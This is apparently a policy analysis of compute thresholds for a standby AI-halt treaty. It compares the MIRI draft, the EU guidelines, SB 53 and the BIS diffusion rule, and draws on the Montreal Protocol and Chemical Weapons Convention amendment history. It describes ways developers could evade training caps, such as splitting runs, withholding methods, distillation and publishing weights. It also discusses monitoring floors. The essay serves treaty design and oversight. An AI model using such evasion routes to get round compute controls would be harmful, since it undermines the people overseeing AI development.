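| EU guidelines: a modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | Still the same model, so existing duties continue | No new provider, at 3 percent of the line (1.7 × 10^26) |
| SB 53: later training is added to the original total | Total of 5.05 × 10^26, so still a frontier model | Still a frontier model, but the company is apparently not a "frontier developer" |

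The European Commission uses the one-third line in its guidelines to decide when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original took, the line for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, which can be much lower. The run in the example would then be over the line, so a company that knows less about its starting model faces a stricter rule.

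The EU rule suits its purpose of leaving small businesses alone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they have to document only what they changed. In a halt treaty, the same one-third threshold would be useless, because a third of 10^27 FLOP, the low estimate for Astra, is 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 330 times the most that the MIRI draft permits for a new model.

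The Commission has a good argument for a relative line. Training on each token takes more FLOP when a model has more parameters, so a fixed limit restricts large models more. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 70 billion active parameters on about 240 billion more tokens, but a model with a trillion on only about 17 billion. Although this would be unfair in a law about paperwork, it suits a halt because the tightest restriction falls on the models closest to being dangerous.

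MIRI's reasoning still has a gap, even with the fixed limit. In explaining its thresholds, MIRI recommends keeping AI capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP does this for new models as long as algorithms stay the same. But post-training starts from models already at the frontier, so approved post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP are the most likely way for a company to build something better than the best existing model without breaking the treaty.

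SB 53 has a different gap. The law's text, listed as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, counts the original run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation to train the model. A company that downloads a frontier model and adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP appears to have no duties under the law, even though its model is above the threshold.

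### Many small runs

A company that wants to add 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to an existing model could split it into smaller runs, because the MIRI draft sets its limits per run. Fifty runs of 10^23 FLOP would be lawful with approval, though inspectors would notice the series. Five hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would not have to be reported, and a thousand H100s could finish all of them in about two months.

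The EU guidelines count all the computation that the original provider uses on a model, from the start of pre-training onwards. For other companies, the guidelines refer only to the computation used for "the modification" and don't specify how to treat successive modifications. If three companies in turn each add just under a third to the computation already used on the model, the total grows by a factor of (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, and none of them becomes a provider.

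SB 53's cumulative count handles repeated runs best, but a treaty could not adopt it unchanged. Any existing model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would already be over the cap, so a hospital could not fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 on its records, and a developer could not fix a security flaw in its own model. The treaty could instead start a separate count on activation day. For each version of a model, it would add up all further training that contributed to that version's parameters, whoever did it, and limit the sum to 10^23 FLOP.

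Under this rule, two hospitals that separately fine-tune the same model do not use up each other's allowance, because neither contributes to the other's version. If a developer trains fifty copies with 10^23 FLOP each and then averages their parameters, the result counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission already counts merged models this way. Developers would need to report when a version's sum passes 10^22 FLOP, even if every run was below that.

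Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. The Commission would decide case by case who has modified the model, and considers control of the parameters an important factor. A treaty should make the company responsible, since it can see all its customers' runs and add them up.

### Which models count as existing

The MIRI draft's post-training rule depends on whether a model existed when the agreement entered into force. That date is sensible for an agreement that takes effect at once. But suppose a standby treaty enters into force in 2028 and is activated in 2031. A model from 2027 could receive up to 10^23 FLOP per run. The developer of a model from 2030 could resume its pre-training from a saved checkpoint and argue that this was not post-training because the model had never been adapted to any task. If that argument succeeded, the newest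 and probably strongest models would get a limit ten times higher, 10^24 FLOP.

If the treaty used the date of signature, even more models would be too new to count as existing. "Existing" should therefore mean existing at activation. This gives developers who expect a halt a reason to finish models quickly, because finished models stay in service. Drafters could reduce the rush by setting the cutoff at the day a party formally requests activation, so that companies gain nothing by hurrying during the vote, but they cannot do much about companies that anticipate the request.

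The parties will also need proof of which models existed on the reference date. While the treaty is dormant, companies could register each finished model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its parameter file. The code reveals nothing about the parameters, but changes completely if anyone alters even one of them. The register would close on the reference date, and any model missing from it would be treated as new, so all its training would count. Later versions would need an entry naming the registered model they came from. The treaty body could register open-weight models itself, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a published file.

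A reference date determines which models get the post-training allowance, but not how capable those models will be. If drafters set the allowance at 10^23 FLOP with the models of 2025 in mind, they will permit the same amount of training on whatever models exist in 2031.

### Models that nobody can recall

A government can order a company to stop training a model kept on its own computers, but it can do little about a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using such models, and rely on preventing large modifications. Preventing them is realistic when the training needs hundreds of chips. But 16 unmonitored H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, and can finish a run like the one in *s1* in less than half an hour.

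Delaying the halt makes this problem worse. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* forecasts that any frontier capability will become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because open-weight models that run on a personal computer catch up quickly. If that continues, almost everything frontier models could do a year before the halt will be publicly available when it begins.

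A dormant treaty does not stop anyone from publishing model parameters. The parties could agree to restrict publication as soon as they sign, but some governments would then refuse to sign. After activation, the treaty should at least forbid companies to publish strong models they had kept private. Otherwise a company that can no longer sell a better model might give its best one away, and the limit on post-training would become much harder to enforce.

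### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How much these small runs matter depends partly on what post-training does to a model. One view is that it only draws out abilities the model acquired in pre-training. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries. In k independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60 percent, the model seems to have learned something new, but a user could have got the answer from the original model by trying repeatedly.

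In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones. This suggests that the training made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

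Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found evidence for the opposite view. They trained a small model for longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some of those tasks where the original failed however many attempts it had. The two results may be compatible, if short runs mostly draw out existing abilities and longer ones add to them. Epoch AI's estimate that post-training is now worth as much as pre-training doesn't settle whether post-training adds abilities, because benchmark scores usually reflect one attempt.

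If post-training only draws out abilities a model already has, officials could estimate the most it might do by giving it thousands of attempts on activation day, and a limit on pre-training would achieve most of the halt's purpose. But if post-training adds abilities, no test of the existing model can show what it might be able to do after further training.

Even the first view is less reassuring for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 50-step intrusion into a network about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Running the original model 200 times would not achieve the same result, because the network's defenders would notice the failures. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore create a danger that did not exist in practice before.

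Researchers could test the question with an open-weight model. They would train copies of it with reinforcement learning, in runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, then let every copy and the original make thousands of attempts at newly written problems. The problems should require working programs or proofs that software can check, because a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck. If larger runs keep increasing the number of solved problems that the original never solves, reinforcement learning is creating abilities. At MIRI's price, the largest run would cost about $100,000, and a treaty body could repeat the experiment every year while the treaty is dormant. If the number of new abilities was still rising at 10^23 FLOP, the parties would have good reason to lower the limit before activation.

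## Formulas that could move the threshold automatically

Any cap set at signature will permit stronger models by the time the treaty is activated. Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a threshold current. A law can set a fixed number for officials to revise, as the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order both did, or it can set a rule that changes the number automatically. A rule suits a standby treaty because governments agree to it once, at signature, and later changes don't need the vote of a government whose companies are about to pass the limit.

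A formula can adjust the threshold based on the date, experiments on efficiency, the size of other models or a capability score. The formulas and sample clauses below are illustrations unless they come from a named law or proposal.

### Dividing the cap by a set factor each year

The simplest rule needs only a calendar. If C₀ is the cap at signature and s is a factor that the drafters choose, the cap after t years is

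cap = C₀ / s^t

A clause could read:

> On each anniversary of signature, the limit on training falls to one third of its previous value.

If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP, companies could train with up to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. They would know the limit years ahead, and nobody could distort it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's data.

Its weakness is that the drafters have to guess s, and estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, g, range from less than 2 to about 60. If they guess wrong, the cap after t years permits a model that would have needed this much computation at signature:

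C₀ × (g / s)^t

The drafters want this to stay at 10^24. After two years, it would instead come to:

| Scheduled factor s | Cap on paper after 2 years | Real effect if g = 3 | If g = 6 | If g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

If the drafters schedule a factor of 3 and efficiency grows 16-fold, the treaty permits models that are in effect 28 times larger than they intended. If they schedule 16 and efficiency only triples, the treaty stops runs a twenty-eighth as large as those that worried them. The nominal cap would then be less computation than 16 H100s can perform in three days, and a government with many small laboratories might never vote to activate the halt.

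Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. If society gets better at handling a given level of capability, for instance because defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. It is much less reassuring to someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence, so the right value of s depends partly on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

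The schedule should also slow down once the halt begins, if the treaty restricts research on algorithms. Suppose the treaty is dormant for three years with s = 3, which brings the cap to 3.7 × 10^22. If s then drops to 1.2, the cap takes another seven years to reach 10^22, compared with 14 months at the old rate.

A falling cap is also unnecessary for training runs restricted to a list of approved techniques. If inspectors allow only methods that existed when the treaty was signed, these runs gain nothing from later discoveries, so lowering their cap every year only makes them weaker. Drafters should use either the falling cap or the list for these runs, not both.

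### Re-measuring the computation behind a reference model

Instead of guessing the rate, a treaty body could measure it. The parties name a reference model at signature, and every year testers find the least computation with which they can match its performance. If that amount was R₀ at signature and is R now,

cap = C₀ × R / R₀

> Each year the technical body shall determine the least computation needed to reproduce the reference model's results, and shall lower the limit in the same proportion.

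Suppose training the reference model took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed, and two years later testers can match its performance with 8 × 10^22. If the cap started at 10^24, it would fall to 8 × 10^22. A sudden advance on the scale of the transformer would lower the cap at the next measurement, whereas a schedule set in advance would not account for it.

This index is a version of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use it. Few researchers had studied it, and they had not agreed on which performance to compare, at what stage of a model's life, or with which prompts. Heim and Koessler thought a standard measure could eventually emerge, calculated from an agreed basket of tests, and compared it to GDP per head.

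Some of these objections are weaker for a treaty, because the parties can name the reference model, tests and prompts when they sign, and the index then only has to stay consistent from year to year. The harder problem remains, which is that a company wanting a high cap will withhold its best methods. If its secret recipe needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the best recipe available to the testers needs 2 × 10^23, the cap will be almost seven times too high, and that company will benefit most.

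Other parties would prefer a low number. A government whose companies already run the strongest models loses little when the cap on new ones falls, and its rivals can no longer catch up. To push the index down, it would have to produce a model that passes the tests with little training compute, which it could do by distilling the reference model or training on the test questions. The treaty should therefore exclude from the index any model that learned from the reference model's outputs, and the testers should keep some questions secret.

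Training a model that matches the reference model gives good evidence that R is no higher than the computation used, but no experiment can show that R isn't lower. The treaty body could search for lower values by paying a prize to anyone who matches the reference model with less computation than the current record. University researchers and former employees of AI companies would then have a reason to reveal methods that the companies keep secret. The body should publish only the new cap, since the winning recipe would also help anyone who plans to cheat. Heim and Koessler warn that even publishing figures for effective compute could expose a company's progress on algorithms and intensify competition.

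Measuring once a year may be too slow. Just before each update, the cap would be 3 times too high if g is 3, and 16 times too high if g is 16. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to reconsider the threshold in the US executive order at least every couple of months. If testers measured every two months, the cap would be at most 1.2 times too high if g is 3, and 1.6 times if g is 16, but they would need to do six rounds of training a year.

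The index should leave out the price and speed of chips, because cheaper chips let more companies afford a run of 10^24 FLOP but don't change the model that the run produces. The EU AI Act directs the European Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it amends the Act's threshold, and Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding.

### Setting the limit relative to other models

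Some rules define the threshold by what other developers have done. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold at the size of the largest model so far, or ten times below it. If L is the largest known run and k is the chosen factor, the treaty would cover every run above

cap = L / k

> The treaty covers any run that uses more than one tenth of the computation of the largest known run.

For regulators, this has a real advantage. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* compared it with fixed thresholds by projecting the total computation available for AI, which it expected to grow about fourfold a year, and dividing the part used for training among runs of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The median forecasts were:

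| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

An agency with a fixed threshold needs more staff every year, while one with a relative threshold examines about 15 new models a year. The forecast ranges are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 7 to 35 within a factor of ten of the largest training run that year. The underlying database also leaves out many smaller models, so the counts at the lower thresholds are probably too low. The median forecast of two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 already looks reasonable, since William Fithian's estimate of the chips and time used to train GPT-6 Astra implies at least 10^27 FLOP.

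The relative count stays level because the threshold rises with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites a four- to fivefold yearly increase in frontier training compute over the past decade. The largest 2023 model in its data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Astra took 10^27, the largest runs have grown about threefold a year since 2023, and faster if Fithian's figures are too low.

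A halt treaty with this rule would get weaker every year it stayed dormant. With L at 10^27 and k at 10, the cap would start at 10^26, a hundred times the MIRI draft's. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the cap would reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, and a halt activated then would let any company train with more than six times as much computation as Astra. If better algorithms also triple efficiency every year, the capability the cap permits would grow as if computation were rising 12-fold (4 × 3) a year, or more than 1,700-fold in three years.

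Activation would stop L from growing only if nobody anywhere trained a larger model. If a country outside the treaty did so, or the treaty exempted a joint international laboratory that did, L would grow and every party's cap would grow with it. An illegal run would have the same effect unless the clause excluded it. Companies that expect a halt would also gain by overstating the size of their largest run, since a bigger L would raise the cap on their later runs.

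A small change of wording has the opposite result. If the clause refers to the largest run *of the past year* instead of the largest ever, the cap falls at least tenfold every year, and the drafters might not notice that they have written this. In the first year of the halt, companies may train up to 10^26 FLOP. The largest run that year is 10^26 at most, so the cap is at most 10^25 the next year and at most 10^22 in the fifth.

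The United States briefly adopted a relative threshold based on open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) in January 2025, and it required a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the controls began at 10^26 operations, and the law firm expected BIS to raise the number by amendment. But the rule also had a part that moved without any amendment. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. If M is that minimum, the threshold was in effect

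the larger of 10^26 and M

Export officials gain little by restricting a file that is no better than one anyone can download, but *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exempting such files, together with the other exemptions, made the threshold "largely symbolic".

Whether a model is exempt can depend on how M is worded. Gibson Dunn summarises the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which tests capability rather than training compute. Suppose matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and a company with better methods uses 2 × 10^26 to train a model that beats it. The controls would apply under Gibson Dunn's summary, because the model is more powerful, but not under Perkins Coie's, because it took fewer operations. If "minimum" takes account of the newest methods, M also falls as algorithms improve and rises whenever someone publishes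 the weights of a stronger model.

The rule also set a relative limit on further training. According to Perkins Coie, the controls applied to anyone who built a closed model on an open one if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* instead calculates the 25 percent from the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. These readings can give very different limits, and a company facing a prohibition would choose the reading with the higher limit.

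The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so no exporter ever had to calculate M (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that BIS still planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement.

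In a halt treaty, the same rule would let companies train new models up to the level of the best published one. Those models would add nothing that the public doesn't already have, but anyone could raise the limit by publishing a better model. The treaty would therefore give a company that wanted to train a larger model a reason to release its current one, and no government can undo a release.

A relative threshold is more useful for deciding who must report to the treaty body during the dormant years than for defining the ban, which needs a different rule. About 15 models a year is a manageable number for a new inspectorate to learn on, and the rising threshold matters little while nothing is prohibited.

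### Tightening limits as a capability score rises

Lifland and colleagues would adjust their minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work according to a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but give no formula. One possible version halves whatever the treaty leaves free each time the best model's score rises by ten points. If I₀ is the best score at signature and I is the best score now,

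limit = starting limit × 2^(−(I − I₀)/10)

> For every ten points by which the highest score exceeds its level at signature, the limit falls by half.

The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. By then, the 5 percent of compute that Lifland and colleagues' minimums leave free would have shrunk to about 1.5 percent. A company with 100,000 chips would have about 1,500 free chips instead of 5,000, although a company that tripled its chips in the meantime would still have about 4,600. The same formula would lower a FLOP cap of 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^23.

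The FLOP version can lower the cap even when training methods haven't improved, because the best score also rises when companies train with more computation. If the frontier gained 17 points only because companies bought more chips, the formula would cut the cap by more than two thirds, even though a run of 10^24 FLOP would be no more capable than before. Drafters can avoid this by using the score of the best model trained at or below the cap. That score rises only when methods improve.

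The frontier score makes more sense for shares of compute, because research becomes more dangerous as the models doing it become more capable. But the score rises only after someone has trained a better model, so the limit always tightens late. During a halt, nobody lawfully trains a new frontier model, so the best score and the limit both stay fixed, even if researchers are secretly finding better methods.

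Lifland and colleagues would make the score harder to game by including private benchmarks and letting outside testers examine models that companies use only internally. Private benchmarks keep a company from raising its score by training on the answers, but not from hiding what its model can do. While the treaty is dormant, a company that advertises its scores has a commercial reason not to hide its model's abilities, but that reason disappears once a halt keeps new products off the market.

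Lifland and colleagues' nine-month delay before companies may use a new model for AI research also sets a threshold that moves automatically. While training continues, the permitted level trails the frontier by nine months, but during a halt it would catch up. Nine months after the last model finished training, companies could use every existing model for research, so a treaty meant to keep the strongest models out of that work would have to freeze the permitted list on activation day.

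### The floor set by what inspectors can see

A formula can set the cap at any level, but the treaty works only if inspectors can detect violations. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 each year reaches 10^22 after 4.2 years. It takes 2.6 years if the cap falls by a factor of 6 each year, and 1.7 years if it falls by a factor of 16.

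Below that point, a lower number restricts only those who obey it. A university that reports its runs would have to stop, while a secret group with 16 chips could carry on as before. Automatic updating therefore needs a floor, F, which depends on how many chips can escape notice and for how long:

F = unmonitored chips × operations per second × time before detection

A floor of 10^22 FLOP assumes that inspectors find every small cluster within a week, which would be very hard. MIRI hopes only that they might detect a two-year run, which is how long 16 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a secret run can last six months, the floor F is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a cap that falls threefold a year reaches it after only 15 months.

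The number of chips may also be too optimistic. MIRI concedes that even the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and in its draft treaty it expects serious difficulty in finding fewer than 100 chips. A hundred H100s running for six months would perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors can't find clusters of that size, the cap of 10^24 will already be below the floor of what they can detect when the treaty is signed.

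Governments can lower the floor by monitoring smaller clusters, but only for about two years. If the treaty cut the permitted cluster size by a factor of 3 each year to keep pace with better algorithms, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to account for ordinary workstations.

A treaty could combine the schedule, the efficiency index and the floor:

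cap = the larger of F and (the lower of the scheduled cap and the index cap)

Suppose that after two years the schedule gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the testers' index gives 4 × 10^22 because of a sudden advance, and F is 10^22. The cap is then 4 × 10^22. If companies had withheld their methods and the index had been 5 × 10^23, the schedule would still have kept the cap at 1.1 × 10^23. The combination limits what companies can gain by distorting the index upwards, but it does not stop a government from pushing it down, so the rules against distillation and leaked test questions still matter.

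Once the formula gives a number below the floor F, the cap stops falling but algorithms keep improving, so the treaty then has to rely on tracking chips and restricting research. Drafters can calculate the latest date this could happen from the schedule alone. For a treaty signed in January 2027 with a floor of 10^22, the date is March 2031 at an annual factor of 3, mid-2029 at 6 and August 2028 at 16. They could make that date the treaty's deadline for registering small clusters, whether or not anyone has activated the halt.

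## Who may change the definition without a new treaty

A formula covers only the changes its drafters foresaw. If someone invents a way of training that hardly needs AI chips, or the reference model turns out to be a bad choice, somebody must have the authority to correct the text. An ordinary treaty amendment takes years, because governments have to agree on it and then ratify it at home.

Treaties usually put the principle in an article and the numbers in an annex that is easier to change. In a halt treaty, the article would prohibit training "above the limit in Annex 1", and the annex would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues leave many details of the MIRI draft to annexes, but put their thresholds in Article II to make the text more concrete. This could lead to a dispute over how the thresholds may be changed, because Article XIV defines any revision of the articles as an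 amendment but also lets the treaty's technical body change "specific definitions". Moving the thresholds to an annex would settle which procedure applies.

### The two vetoes in the MIRI draft

Under Article III, a Director-General leads the technical body and proposes changes on its behalf. An Executive Council sits above the Director-General. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council's members as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Either government can veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council acts only by consensus.

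Under Article XIII, the technical body could test models that developers train within the limits, to find out what a given amount of computation can now achieve and whether the thresholds need revising. It would also look for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. Article XIV adds a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may be too long.

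The draft presents the consensus rule as a strength because neither government can give in to short-term pressure and relax the limits alone. But the rule protects the treaty only if a fixed limit stays equally strict as training methods improve. Suppose an advance on the scale of the transformer cuts the computation needed for a dangerous model sixtyfold. The technical body proposes lowering the limit from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but the government whose company invented the method has the most to lose and vetoes the change. Because the limit stays at 10^24, that government has in effect relaxed the treaty sixtyfold without the other's consent, unless the draft's list of approved techniques excludes the new method.

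The Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A company with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so lowering a limit immediately could stop the run in time. But if either government then withholds its approval, the company can start again on day 31.

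The urgent procedure is weaker than the ordinary one in one respect, because an urgent change needs both governments to vote for it. An ordinary change appears to stand unless a Council member vetoes it, so a government that would rather not take a public position can let it pass. Drafters could instead keep an urgent reduction in force until both governments vote to end it. That would give the Director-General a lot of power, and under the draft, dismissing a Director-General also takes both governments' votes. But a Director-General who wants a second four-year term needs both governments' support and would probably use the power sparingly.

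Other countries may recommend amendments but have no vote on them. An amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree on it. A country that objects can withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable all its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, would therefore lose a great deal if it withdrew over a number it disagreed with.

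The two existing laws with compute thresholds differ in what happens to a proposed change if legislators do nothing. The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Under SB 53, a California state department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, but these take effect only if the legislature passes a new law.

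### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can use what the treaty calls an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. *Article 2*, in the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the procedure. Governments must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification, without ratification, and binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

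The parties have used this power at seven meetings, and the limits on CFCs, a family of gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, became much stricter as a result. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2* required countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. After the adjustments, the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires 25 percent from 1994 and zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and later dates for developing countries.

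Adjustments also took effect fairly quickly, in two cases about eight months after adoption. The parties adopted one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted another in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of it entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

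The parties to the Montreal Protocol can reduce a listed chemical to zero through the easier adjustment procedure, but they need a formal amendment to add a new chemical, as they did for hydrofluorocarbons in Kigali. A government therefore knew when it joined which industries it was exposing to adjustments. A halt treaty could likewise let a majority lower the limit on training but require a full amendment to extend the halt to inference.

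The original text also made one of its cuts, the reduction to 50 percent, automatic unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. In the MIRI draft, a single government can stop a cut.

Adjustments worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a US court ruling (Randolph and Edwards, 2006), describes the history. In 1997, the parties adjusted the protocol to end production in developed countries by 2005. Because farmers had no comparable substitute, the parties could still exempt uses they agreed were critical. The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and granted 8,942 tons at an extraordinary meeting the following March.

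Large training runs are more like methyl bromide than CFCs, because AI companies have no substitute for them. If a majority can impose a lower limit, the governments that lose the vote will probably apply for exemptions. The same majority should not be able to grant those exemptions without evidence, because otherwise the lower limit may achieve little.

### How Novichok reached the list of chemical weapons

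The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its schedules list chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how hard it was to change the schedules, although the convention has a simplified procedure for doing so. The schedules came into force in April 1997 and stayed the same until June 2020. During those years, published accounts claimed that Soviet scientists had worked on Novichoks, nerve agents more toxic than any in the schedules. Governments took up the issue at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

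The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia called the proposal politically motivated. Arms Control Today reported that the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council nevertheless approved it by consensus in January 2019, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. No country had a veto, because an objection from any party within 90 days would only send the proposal to a vote of all the parties.

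Russia also made its own proposal. The annual conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The decision was by consensus, according to the Associated Press' *Novichok, nerve agent used in Russian ex-spy poisoning* (2019). Adopting Russia's proposal alongside the first probably made consensus easier. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, 180 days after the OPCW notified governments. The whole procedure took just under 20 months.

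The delay did limited harm because the general ban already covered Novichoks. Listing them added duties to declare them and admit inspectors. The MIRI draft has a similar structure, with a general ban on superintelligence alongside its FLOP limits. But a general ban is less useful against superintelligence than against chemical weapons. Laboratories can identify a nerve agent after an attack, and governments can then respond. If an illegal training run produces a superintelligence, governments may be unable to respond. Listing a danger does not guarantee compliance either. Two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok.

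A delay that is tolerable for chemicals can make a FLOP limit obsolete. The table shows how much a fixed limit would weaken during each procedure if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold or 16-fold a year.

| Procedure | Time from start to effect | Weakening at 3 a year | At 16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment, including six months' notice | About 14 months | 3.6-fold | 25-fold |
| Novichok listing | Just under 20 months | 6-fold | 95-fold |
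| Waiting for the MIRI draft's first review conference | 36 months | 27-fold | 4,100-fold |

Even the fastest of these is too slow at 16 a year, unless the treaty body proposes each reduction well before it becomes necessary.

### Computer exports and missile tests

From the 1990s, the US government repeatedly raised the computer speed above which exporters needed a licence, because ordinary business machines kept reaching it. Raising the limit was easy, since exporters wanted it and no foreign government had to agree. But Congress's auditors found that buyers could get around the limit by connecting several permitted machines into a cluster. Changing the limit could not fix this, because the rule measured each machine separately. A treaty body therefore needs authority to change the method of measurement as well as the limit.

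The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a few defences against long-range missiles. To stop either side from turning ordinary air defences into missile defences, it also banned testing other systems "in an ABM mode", but it set no numerical limits for what counted as such a test. As defences against shorter-range missiles improved, it became harder to tell which tests were allowed. In 1997, negotiators agreed on limits for the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests.

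The United States never ratified the 1997 agreements and left the treaty in 2002. The two sides had turned a vague principle into numbers they could check, but 25 years after signing the treaty, they still needed ratification to bring those numbers into force. If the original treaty had included an annex for such numbers, with its own procedure for changing them, the 1997 agreements might have taken effect, though this would not have kept the United States in a treaty it wanted to leave.

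### Why lowering a limit is harder than raising it

Political pressure on a treaty body favours higher limits. Raising a limit doesn't force anyone to stop anything, but lowering one may end a project that a company has already paid for, and the company will complain to its government. Yet a mistaken increase does more lasting harm. If a limit is too low, developers lose some time before the parties raise it, whereas models trained under a limit that was too high will still exist after the parties correct it.

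The MIRI draft lets each government veto any change to the limit, whether an increase or a reduction. A better rule would require both governments' consent to raise the limit but make lowering it easier. For example, either government could lower the limit alone, by at most half every six months. That would allow a fourfold reduction per year, which is enough to keep up with algorithms that improve threefold a year, but not sixteenfold.

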